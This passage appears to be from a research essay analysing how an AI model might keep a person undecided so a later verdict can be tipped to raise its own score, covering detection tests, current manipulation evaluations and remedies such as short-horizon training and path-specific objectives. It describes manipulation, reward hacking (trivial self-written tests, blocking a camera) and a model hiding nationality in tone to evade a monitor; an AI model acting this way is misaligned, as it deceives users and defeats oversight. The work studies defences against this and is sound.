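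Asking people twice is less effective at detecting a system that only partly follows the strategy, as Kunievsky's persuader often does. If the system moved people from 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.7, the repeat rate would be 56.4%, and researchers would need about 580 people per group. They would also need more people if participants remembered their first answers. If half of all participants repeated their first answer from memory, the repeat rates would be 82.2% without manipulation and 75% with it, and the number needed per group would rise from 180 to about 500.

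Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, show how such a test can work with real people. They asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over up to ten sessions in two weeks. They mixed these with dozens of other choices and shuffled the layout to make the repeats harder to notice. Across two studies, people changed their answers to the controversial choices about 10% to 18% of the time.

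In one of those choices, 53% of answers favoured one patient and 47% the other. Most participants were not near indifference, though the totals alone would also fit a group in which everyone was undecided. On average, each participant gave their own more common answer 86% of the time, whereas someone with no leaning would reach only about 59% by chance over 20 repetitions.

### Innocent reasons for indecision

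People may be undecided simply because a question is hard, so a low repeat rate would not show that a system had caused the indecision. In the kidney experiments, people changed their answers more often when they found a choice difficult, and also when they took longer to decide. An assistant that asks for permission only in close cases would therefore get hesitant answers even if it had not influenced anyone.

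Some people have no opinion to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues describe work from the 1960s in which people answered the same political questions months apart, and many of their answers were close to random. They suggest checking whether a rating stays the same when the question is repeated or when the wording or order changes. A rating that changes may reflect no preference, or one the person made up on the spot.

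They recommend that developers exclude answers with no preference behind them or give those answers less weight. This can change what a model learns. In their analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Filtering answers this way could also remove evidence that a system was keeping people undecided, since those people would look like unreliable raters.

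An assistant may also leave people undecided because its developer told it to be even-handed. If the evidence is balanced, a fair summary can appropriately bring a confident person closer to the middle.

Systems that learn people's preferences have another reason to seek out indecision. They often ask people to choose between two options, and one method for selecting the pairs, volume removal, favours questions whose answers are equally likely. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains that this can lead to questions that people find very hard to answer. In a user study in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by this method and 15 chosen by a method that maximizes information gain. Participants found the second set easier, and the first included several pairs that they couldn't tell apart.

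Information gain subtracts the randomness of the person's own answers:

information = H(average p) − average H(p)

H is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. In the invented population, asking someone left alone a question yields 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 bits about that person's view, while asking someone the system holds at 0.5 yields nothing. A well-designed preference learner therefore has no reason to keep people undecided. Volume removal can produce hesitant answers, but only by choosing close comparisons, so the same people should answer ordinary questions as firmly as anyone else.

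### Changing what the system needs

A randomized holdout would rule out several of these explanations. The developer would give some managers, chosen at random, a version of the assistant that never discusses the carrier. Hard questions and missing opinions would affect both groups equally, so a lower repeat rate among managers with the regular version would have to come from the assistant. The managers would need to work separately, because one who received the emails might pass the doubts on to a colleague who didn't.

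A fair adviser could have the same effect in a holdout test as a manipulative one. To tell the two apart, testers could change which verdict helps the system while keeping the facts the same, and see whether its advice changes. Otherwise, if the carrier's trial goes well, an honest adviser will also start recommending the carrier, which would look like a push timed to the assistant's needs. Testers could instead give two copies of the assistant identical trial figures, in which the new carrier is faster but burns more fuel. They would score one copy on speed and the other on fuel, and reveal the figures on a date chosen at random.

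| System | While the person is settling on an answer | After it becomes clear which verdict helps the system |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed adviser | Lets the person settle | Gives the same advice whichever verdict helps it |
| Flatterer | Agrees with the person | Still agrees with the person |
| Persuader with a fixed aim | Argues for its side | Keeps arguing for the same side |
| Preference learner | Asks informative questions | Asks the same kinds of questions |
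| System using the holding strategy | Argues against the person's leaning | Argues for the verdict that helps it |

A system that challenges every leaning, or that starts pushing late, isn't necessarily manipulating anyone. A manager may have asked for a critic who does the first, and an ordinary persuader who learns its aim late will do the second. The two together are much harder to explain innocently, particularly if the system stops raising doubts when the verdict no longer affects its score.

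Testing the system's messages can also take far fewer observations than testing people's opinions. Suppose that after the figures arrive, the assistant argues in 70% of cases for the verdict that helps it. Its messages would favour a yes in 70% of cases where a yes helps it and in 30% where a no does. With one message per case, about 21 cases of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Finding the earlier doubts would take longer, because testers would have to follow each case for weeks.

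Without some intervention of this kind, more data may not help. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study simulated people who repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. Some of them misperceive results at fixed rates. For example, a person might see 75% of successes correctly but mistake 15% of failures for successes. An option that works 60% of the time then appears to work

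0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 51%

of the time. The researchers prove that this person's choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased person whose option really does work 51% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which person is which, and machine-learning classifiers were indeed right about half the time.

The same reasoning applies if an assistant, rather than the person's own mind, distorts the results at those rates. A manager's decisions alone wouldn't show whether a carrier's record was really mixed or the assistant had made it look mixed. Someone with access to the delivery records could tell.

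Biechy and colleagues also show that intervening can help detect confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict a confident belief. In their simulations, the observer makes a favoured option fail several times in a row. Unbiased people abandon it, while biased people keep choosing it. The two groups' choices clearly differed after 16 rounds when the observer could force people to choose that option, and after 27 when it couldn't. People who misperceive results at fixed rates may still be indistinguishable after such a test.

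The researchers don't recommend doing this to real users, because so many failures would frustrate people. They also think developers should never fabricate outcomes. They call for consent, low stakes, evidence that participants can verify, and randomized controls to separate changes of belief from tiredness or distrust. In the warehouse, testers could avoid deceiving the manager by having a colleague supply accurate information about the carrier. They could then check whether the assistant responds by arguing the other way.

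### What current manipulation tests measure

Existing tests of language models would probably miss the holding strategy, because most check for movement toward a fixed goal within one conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one of the largest, in which Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read cards that argued for one side.

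The model always had a hidden goal, and in one condition its instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or attempts to make people doubt their own perception. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies in that condition contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. The extra tactics often made no detectable difference to how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them, and some tactics, including appeals to guilt, were associated with less change. Counting suspicious phrases is therefore a poor way to measure a model's influence.

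The measures of belief can also miss a push toward indifference. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as flipped if it crossed 50 to the model's side, and as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on that side moved further toward it. Neither measure would detect a model that pulled a person from 90 to 55, or one that stopped a person at 50 from taking a side.

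A test for indecision could easily raise a false alarm. In the health experiments, people who talked to a model that had not been instructed to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their initial preference than people who read the cards. The model had been instructed to argue for one supplement, and the researchers suggest explanations other than an attempt to keep people undecided. The cards presented their arguments as reviews from focus groups, which may have been unusually convincing, and the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging.

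*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more tactics but used simulated people. Thirteen models each held 1,000 four-turn conversations with GPT-4o, which played a user facing a decision such as a purchase or a career change. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation for 15 manipulative tactics. One of the most common was "strategic sandbagging", in which a model appears weaker or less certain than it is.

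That tactic resembles part of the holding strategy, but it was the only one that correlated positively with independence in the simulated users (0.34). The overall manipulation score correlated negatively with independence (−0.89). Perhaps the judge mistook honest uncertainty for a tactic. The measure of independence may also be unsuitable, since it runs from giving in completely to defending one's own judgment. A user the model had kept undecided would not have given in, and might score well.

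Simulated users can distort the results in other ways. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, the model used more manipulative tactics than it had with real people.

Some tests do check for tactics that weaken a person's confidence. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* labels conversations for gaslighting, which it defines as subtly undermining users' confidence in their own judgment. That label might catch an assistant that told the manager not to trust their instincts, but not one that forwarded an accurate complaint about invoices. It would probably also miss a plan spread over several conversations, as would the filter that Williams and colleagues tried during training.

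### Whether it would count as manipulation

If a test showed that an assistant was keeping managers undecided, we would still have to judge whether that was manipulation. Carroll and colleagues identify four criteria that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The delivery assistant meets some of them more clearly than others.

The assistant has an incentive to keep managers undecided if doing so would increase its reward during training. But the reward alone may not explain the behaviour, because a language model can also learn manipulative habits from the text it is trained to imitate.

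Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that a system behaves as if it were planning for the effect, without claiming anything about whether it has a mind. One way to test this is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to preserve its influence. The comparison that Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define user tampering relies on a similar idea, and so does scoring two copies of the assistant differently. A model's written reasoning might also reveal a plan, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable.

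Covertness is the extent to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to influence them. The manager knows that the assistant sends emails about the carrier, but not why it chose a complaint one week and praise the next. Asking the manager whether the assistant is manipulating them may not help, because people can misunderstand how a system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. True messages can also manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real crashes.

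Harm is the hardest criterion to apply to indecision. On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. But the manager may be right to wait for the trial results, and an assistant that prevented an early commitment might even improve the final decision. The clearest harm would come later, if the assistant used the manager's uncertainty to get a decision that raised its score at the expense of the old carrier's drivers. Weeks of unnecessary doubt could also count as a harm, though people will disagree about how serious a harm it is.

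Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they would like a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. For example, a manager might gladly accept an assistant that challenges whichever option they lean towards until the trial ends, but would probably object on learning that the assistant then stopped giving both sides and argued for whatever raised its score.

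Outsiders would struggle to gather most of this evidence. Companies rarely let independent researchers examine their recommender systems, and when Twitter published parts of its algorithm, it left out the trained model weights that Carroll and colleagues consider most important for an audit. A company that found manipulation in its product would also have reason to keep quiet about it. Yet usually only the company can randomly withhold a system from some users or change what the system's score depends on.

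## What would remove the incentive?

A system gains from keeping a person near indifference only if four things happen: its message changes the person's leaning, the leaning affects a later verdict, the verdict raises the system's score, and training or planning credits the message for that gain. Preventing any of these steps would remove the incentive. But honest advice works through the same steps, so every remedy would also block some useful advice.

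### Rewarding only the next step

A developer can stop giving today's message credit for next month's reward by setting the discount factor γ to zero. Used alone, this would make the delivery assistant less helpful, because it would have no reason to reserve a truck before a busy week. Farquhar and colleagues therefore combine the short horizon with far-sighted approval from an overseer:

score for a step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

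The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the step led to. The assistant would then reserve the truck because the overseer expected that to help, and would raise a doubt about the carrier's invoices only if the overseer thought it worth raising.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its score on these tests rose, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests. When trained with the short horizon, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

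A second experiment came closer to influencing a judge. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten version. The researchers had invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The model trained with the short horizon made decisions that didn't depend on nationality.

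The problem returned when approval depended on results. In this version, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the outcome determined the reward for the summary. The trained model learned to sway the frozen one through tone, even though it optimized only one step. A warehouse overseer who approved emails because similar ones had led to faster deliveries could restore the incentive in the same way.

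Careful human approval takes a lot of work, so developers would probably train a model to imitate it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a small grid world where a system can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the published reference runs, a system with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while one with a short horizon and perfect approval never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, Heath's system also never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for far fewer steps than the original researchers used, so it may have been too bad at the task to cheat.

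A short horizon also leaves some kinds of influence in place. If the last email and the signature fall within one step, a short-sighted assistant still has a reason to use that email to push for the signature. It would also use anything that wins approval immediately, such as clickbait, which Carroll and colleagues cite as one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Krueger and colleagues found that selecting among versions of a system can bring back an incentive that a short horizon had hidden. A capable model with a long-term goal could also still work out the strategy by reasoning.

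The method also reduces performance, because a system trained this way will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize, such as the AlphaGo move that first looked like a blunder to top Go players. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

### Ignoring the route through the person

Another approach keeps the long horizon but changes which effects count. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective credits the system for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part. Designers calculate this by estimating how that part would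 have developed under some default behaviour and using that estimate in place of what the system caused.

In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. It can still respond to where the person is, and takes the short path if they fall in by accident.

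The manager's leaning could be the delicate part of the warehouse example. Lowering it from 70 to 64 was worthwhile only because it made a later reversal easier. If the objective fixes the later leaning at 70 whatever the assistant writes, lowering it loses that benefit and has only a downside. The final push and lock-in also become pointless. This approach suits the holding strategy well because nobody has to decide what the manager ought to think.

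A rough version would compare delivery times with what is normal for whichever carrier the manager chooses, so that the choice itself wouldn't affect the assistant's score. But then the assistant would also have no reason to tell the manager that the new carrier was faster, so the developer would have to reward useful information separately.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested path-specific objectives on Krueger and colleagues' simulated content site. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty to the site. Users' interests changed more slowly than before, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Those interests still changed even when the site chose topics at random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

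Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its accidental influence is mostly harmless. The researchers call this condition stability and say it is hard to prove. The judgment of a person near indifference may not be stable, since a careless remark could change it.

It is also hard to estimate how someone's views would have developed by default. Beyond a single step, experiments generally can't isolate the effect of an action along one path, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. The simplest option is to judge everything by the person's initial preferences, but this can backfire. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that followed his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

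### Learning what people want without steering the answer

Some systems learn their goal from people while pursuing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would limit manipulation of this learning process. The process is unriggable if the system's actions can't change the goal it learns on average. It is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the system is trying to discover. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

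The main example is a child who will ask one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will adopt the answer as a goal. The goal of becoming a banker is easier to achieve and earns 10 points, while the goal of becoming a doctor earns 1.

| What the parents would say | What the child controls by choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The mother would certainly say banker, and the father doctor | The goal itself | Riggable |
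| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Which answer counts, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing, because the child only discovers the answer | Uninfluenceable |

In one simulation, the system learned to avoid asking its parents whether to become a doctor or a banker. Both would have said doctor, but until the system asked, its goal was an equal mixture of the two. It went straight for the banker's money, which earned 4.9 points under the unresolved goal and −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it. Unlike an optimizer that keeps a person undecided, this system left its own goal unsettled, but it also gained by preventing an unwelcome answer.

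Unriggability alone doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides which side a system plays in a chess game, and the system normally earns a point if its side wins. Before the flip, it can arrange to earn the point if its side loses instead. The chance that a white win earns the point is still one half, so the process is unriggable. But the system makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

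The delivery assistant could do something similar by persuading the manager, before the trial, to decide on speed alone. If the trial is equally likely to succeed or fail, the chance of a yes could remain one half, but the verdict would always suit the assistant. The assistant wouldn't have to keep the manager undecided or sway the decision at the end.

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any such process uninfluenceable by giving the system the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy. For example, they could tell it to follow the instructions that someone would have put in an envelope if nobody had switched the system on. The system would then gain nothing by writing its own instructions. In the simulation where both parents say doctor, this version goes straight to the stethoscope and earns 0.9 points.

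The drawback is that designers must decide much in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The system could account for the manager's second thoughts during the trial only if its designers had planned for them.

### Limiting how far a system can move someone

The bounded-influence rule in *Constructive Alignment* restricts influence directly. At each time t, it compares a person's expected preferences with the system to their expected preferences under a reference policy:

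gap(t) = distance between E[preferences with the system] and E[preferences under the reference policy]

No single gap may exceed a limit δ, and the gaps together may not exceed a budget B.

The table applies the rule to the manager from the earlier example, whom the assistant keeps at 50 and who would otherwise have risen to 80. In this version, the rise would have been steady over four weeks.

| Week | Leaning without the assistant | Leaning with the assistant | Distance from the start | Distance from the baseline |
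|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 | 50 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 65 | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 50 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 0 | 30 |

Even the strictest cap on movement from the starting point would never stop the assistant. A total budget of 40, measured against the baseline, would run out in the third week.

Because the rule compares averages, it can miss the holding strategy when nobody can predict which way people would have gone. The penalized recommender training described earlier has the same weakness.

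A cap that is too loose leaves the incentive in place. Suppose the manager would stay at 70 without the assistant. With a cap of 10 points, the assistant can't lower the leaning below 60, so it can't get a no even if the trial fails, and it gains nothing by preparing for one. With a cap of 25, it can lower the leaning to 64 in advance and push it to 50 after a failed trial. The cap has to be smaller than the distance between the person's natural leaning and the threshold of 50, so it can't protect someone who would be at 50 anyway.

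A strict cap would also prevent the assistant from changing the manager's mind with good evidence. *Constructive Alignment* allows different baselines in different settings. For an educational system, the baseline might be a human tutor's influence. The proposal is theoretical and leaves open how to measure preferences and how strict the limits should be.

### Changing the decision rule

People can also change how opinions turn into decisions, without altering the AI system. Kunievsky analyses only simple majorities. The calculations below apply the earlier cost function, c(x) = 10x², to other decision rules and are not from the paper.

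Raising a single cutoff only moves the point where the persuader wants to hold opinion. If a policy needs two-thirds support at every vote, the persuader does best to hold opinion at two thirds instead of one half, where a small push still changes the result. Similarly, a manager who signs only when their leaning reaches 67 can be held near 67.

Separate cutoffs for adopting and reversing a policy work better. Suppose a policy needs two-thirds support to be adopted, then stays in force until support falls to one third. Moving support from two thirds to one third in one step costs 10 × (1/3)² = 1.11, which is more than the prize of 1. But two equal steps cost 0.56 in total, and three cost 0.37. The rule therefore gives less protection when the persuader has time to work gradually.

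The next table shows what the rules are worth to a persuader over an unlimited number of periods. It assumes one move per period, β = 0.9, equally likely states, and a policy that starts in force with two-thirds support.

| Rule | Persuader's long-run value |
|---|---|
| Either rule, without any persuasion | 5.0 |
| Simple majority | 9.8 |
| Adopt at two thirds, reverse at one third | 6.5 |

With cutoffs at one third and two thirds, the persuader begins by lowering support from 67% to about 54%. While the policy suits it, it keeps moving support toward one third so that a reversal will take little persuasion. After a reversal, it starts moving support back toward two thirds. The persuader still uses the holding strategy, but it has to shift opinion from one cutoff to the other for each policy change, whereas at an even split under simple majority rule it can switch policies without further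 persuasion. The disadvantage for everyone else is that an outdated policy can stay in force with only 40% support.

Rotating judges would make preparation less worthwhile. Suppose a company chooses the deciding manager at random from n managers after the trial ends. The assistant would have to prepare all of them, although only one will decide. The gain from doing so is

gain = k · d² · (βq)² ÷ (n + βq)

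where, as before, k sets the cost of persuasion, d is the starting distance from the threshold and q is the chance that the assistant will want the other verdict. With the earlier numbers, the gain falls from 0.056 for one manager to 0.015 for five. This assumes that each manager takes separate effort to persuade. If one message could influence all five at no extra cost, rotation would give no protection.

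An independent judge who never receives the assistant's messages would be harder for it to influence. But someone else would have to give the judge the information that the assistant normally provides, without passing on the assistant's doubts.

The manager could also commit to written criteria before the trial, such as signing if the new carrier cuts delivery times by a day and costs no more than 5% extra. Their leaning on the last day would no longer matter, so neither the earlier doubts nor the final push would help the assistant. The assistant would instead have a reason to influence the criteria, so the manager should write them without its help. Fixed criteria can also lead to a bad decision if something unexpected happens, such as a strike at the new carrier.

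### The value of doubt to the person

A developer might try to stop a system from keeping its users near indifference by penalizing it whenever they remain undecided. The main objection is that staying undecided can benefit the user. For example, a manager who waits for the results of a trial can make a better choice.

Such a penalty could also speed up lock-in, because it would encourage the assistant to strengthen the manager's leaning, just as a reward for enthusiasm does.

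*Constructive Alignment* includes a rule that could cause this problem. It limits the total conflict between a person's different kinds of preferences, such as immediate wants and long-term values, whether or not the system caused that conflict. An assistant could therefore comply by persuading the manager to stop caring about the old carrier's drivers.

Another of its principles is that a system unsure what someone wants should preserve that person's ability to shape their own future. Here, that would leave the manager free to wait and later decide on price, speed or loyalty to the drivers. An assistant using the holding strategy may seem to follow this principle, but it keeps the manager undecided so that the eventual answer can raise its own score. A good remedy would leave the manager's doubt alone and remove the assistant's gain from resolving it one way or the other.

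It also matters whether the manager would endorse how the assistant keeps the question open. *Constructive Alignment* proposes judging the whole course of events by the preferences a person has at the end. This test is weak if the system has shaped those preferences, since Bob would approve of what the system did to him once he had become a conspiracy theorist. The manager's agreement in advance would be better evidence, if they knew how the assistant chose its emails. An assistant could challenge the manager's leaning at their request, then report the trial results without recommending either carrier. This could keep the manager as close to 50 as the holding strategy would, but the manager would make the final decision.
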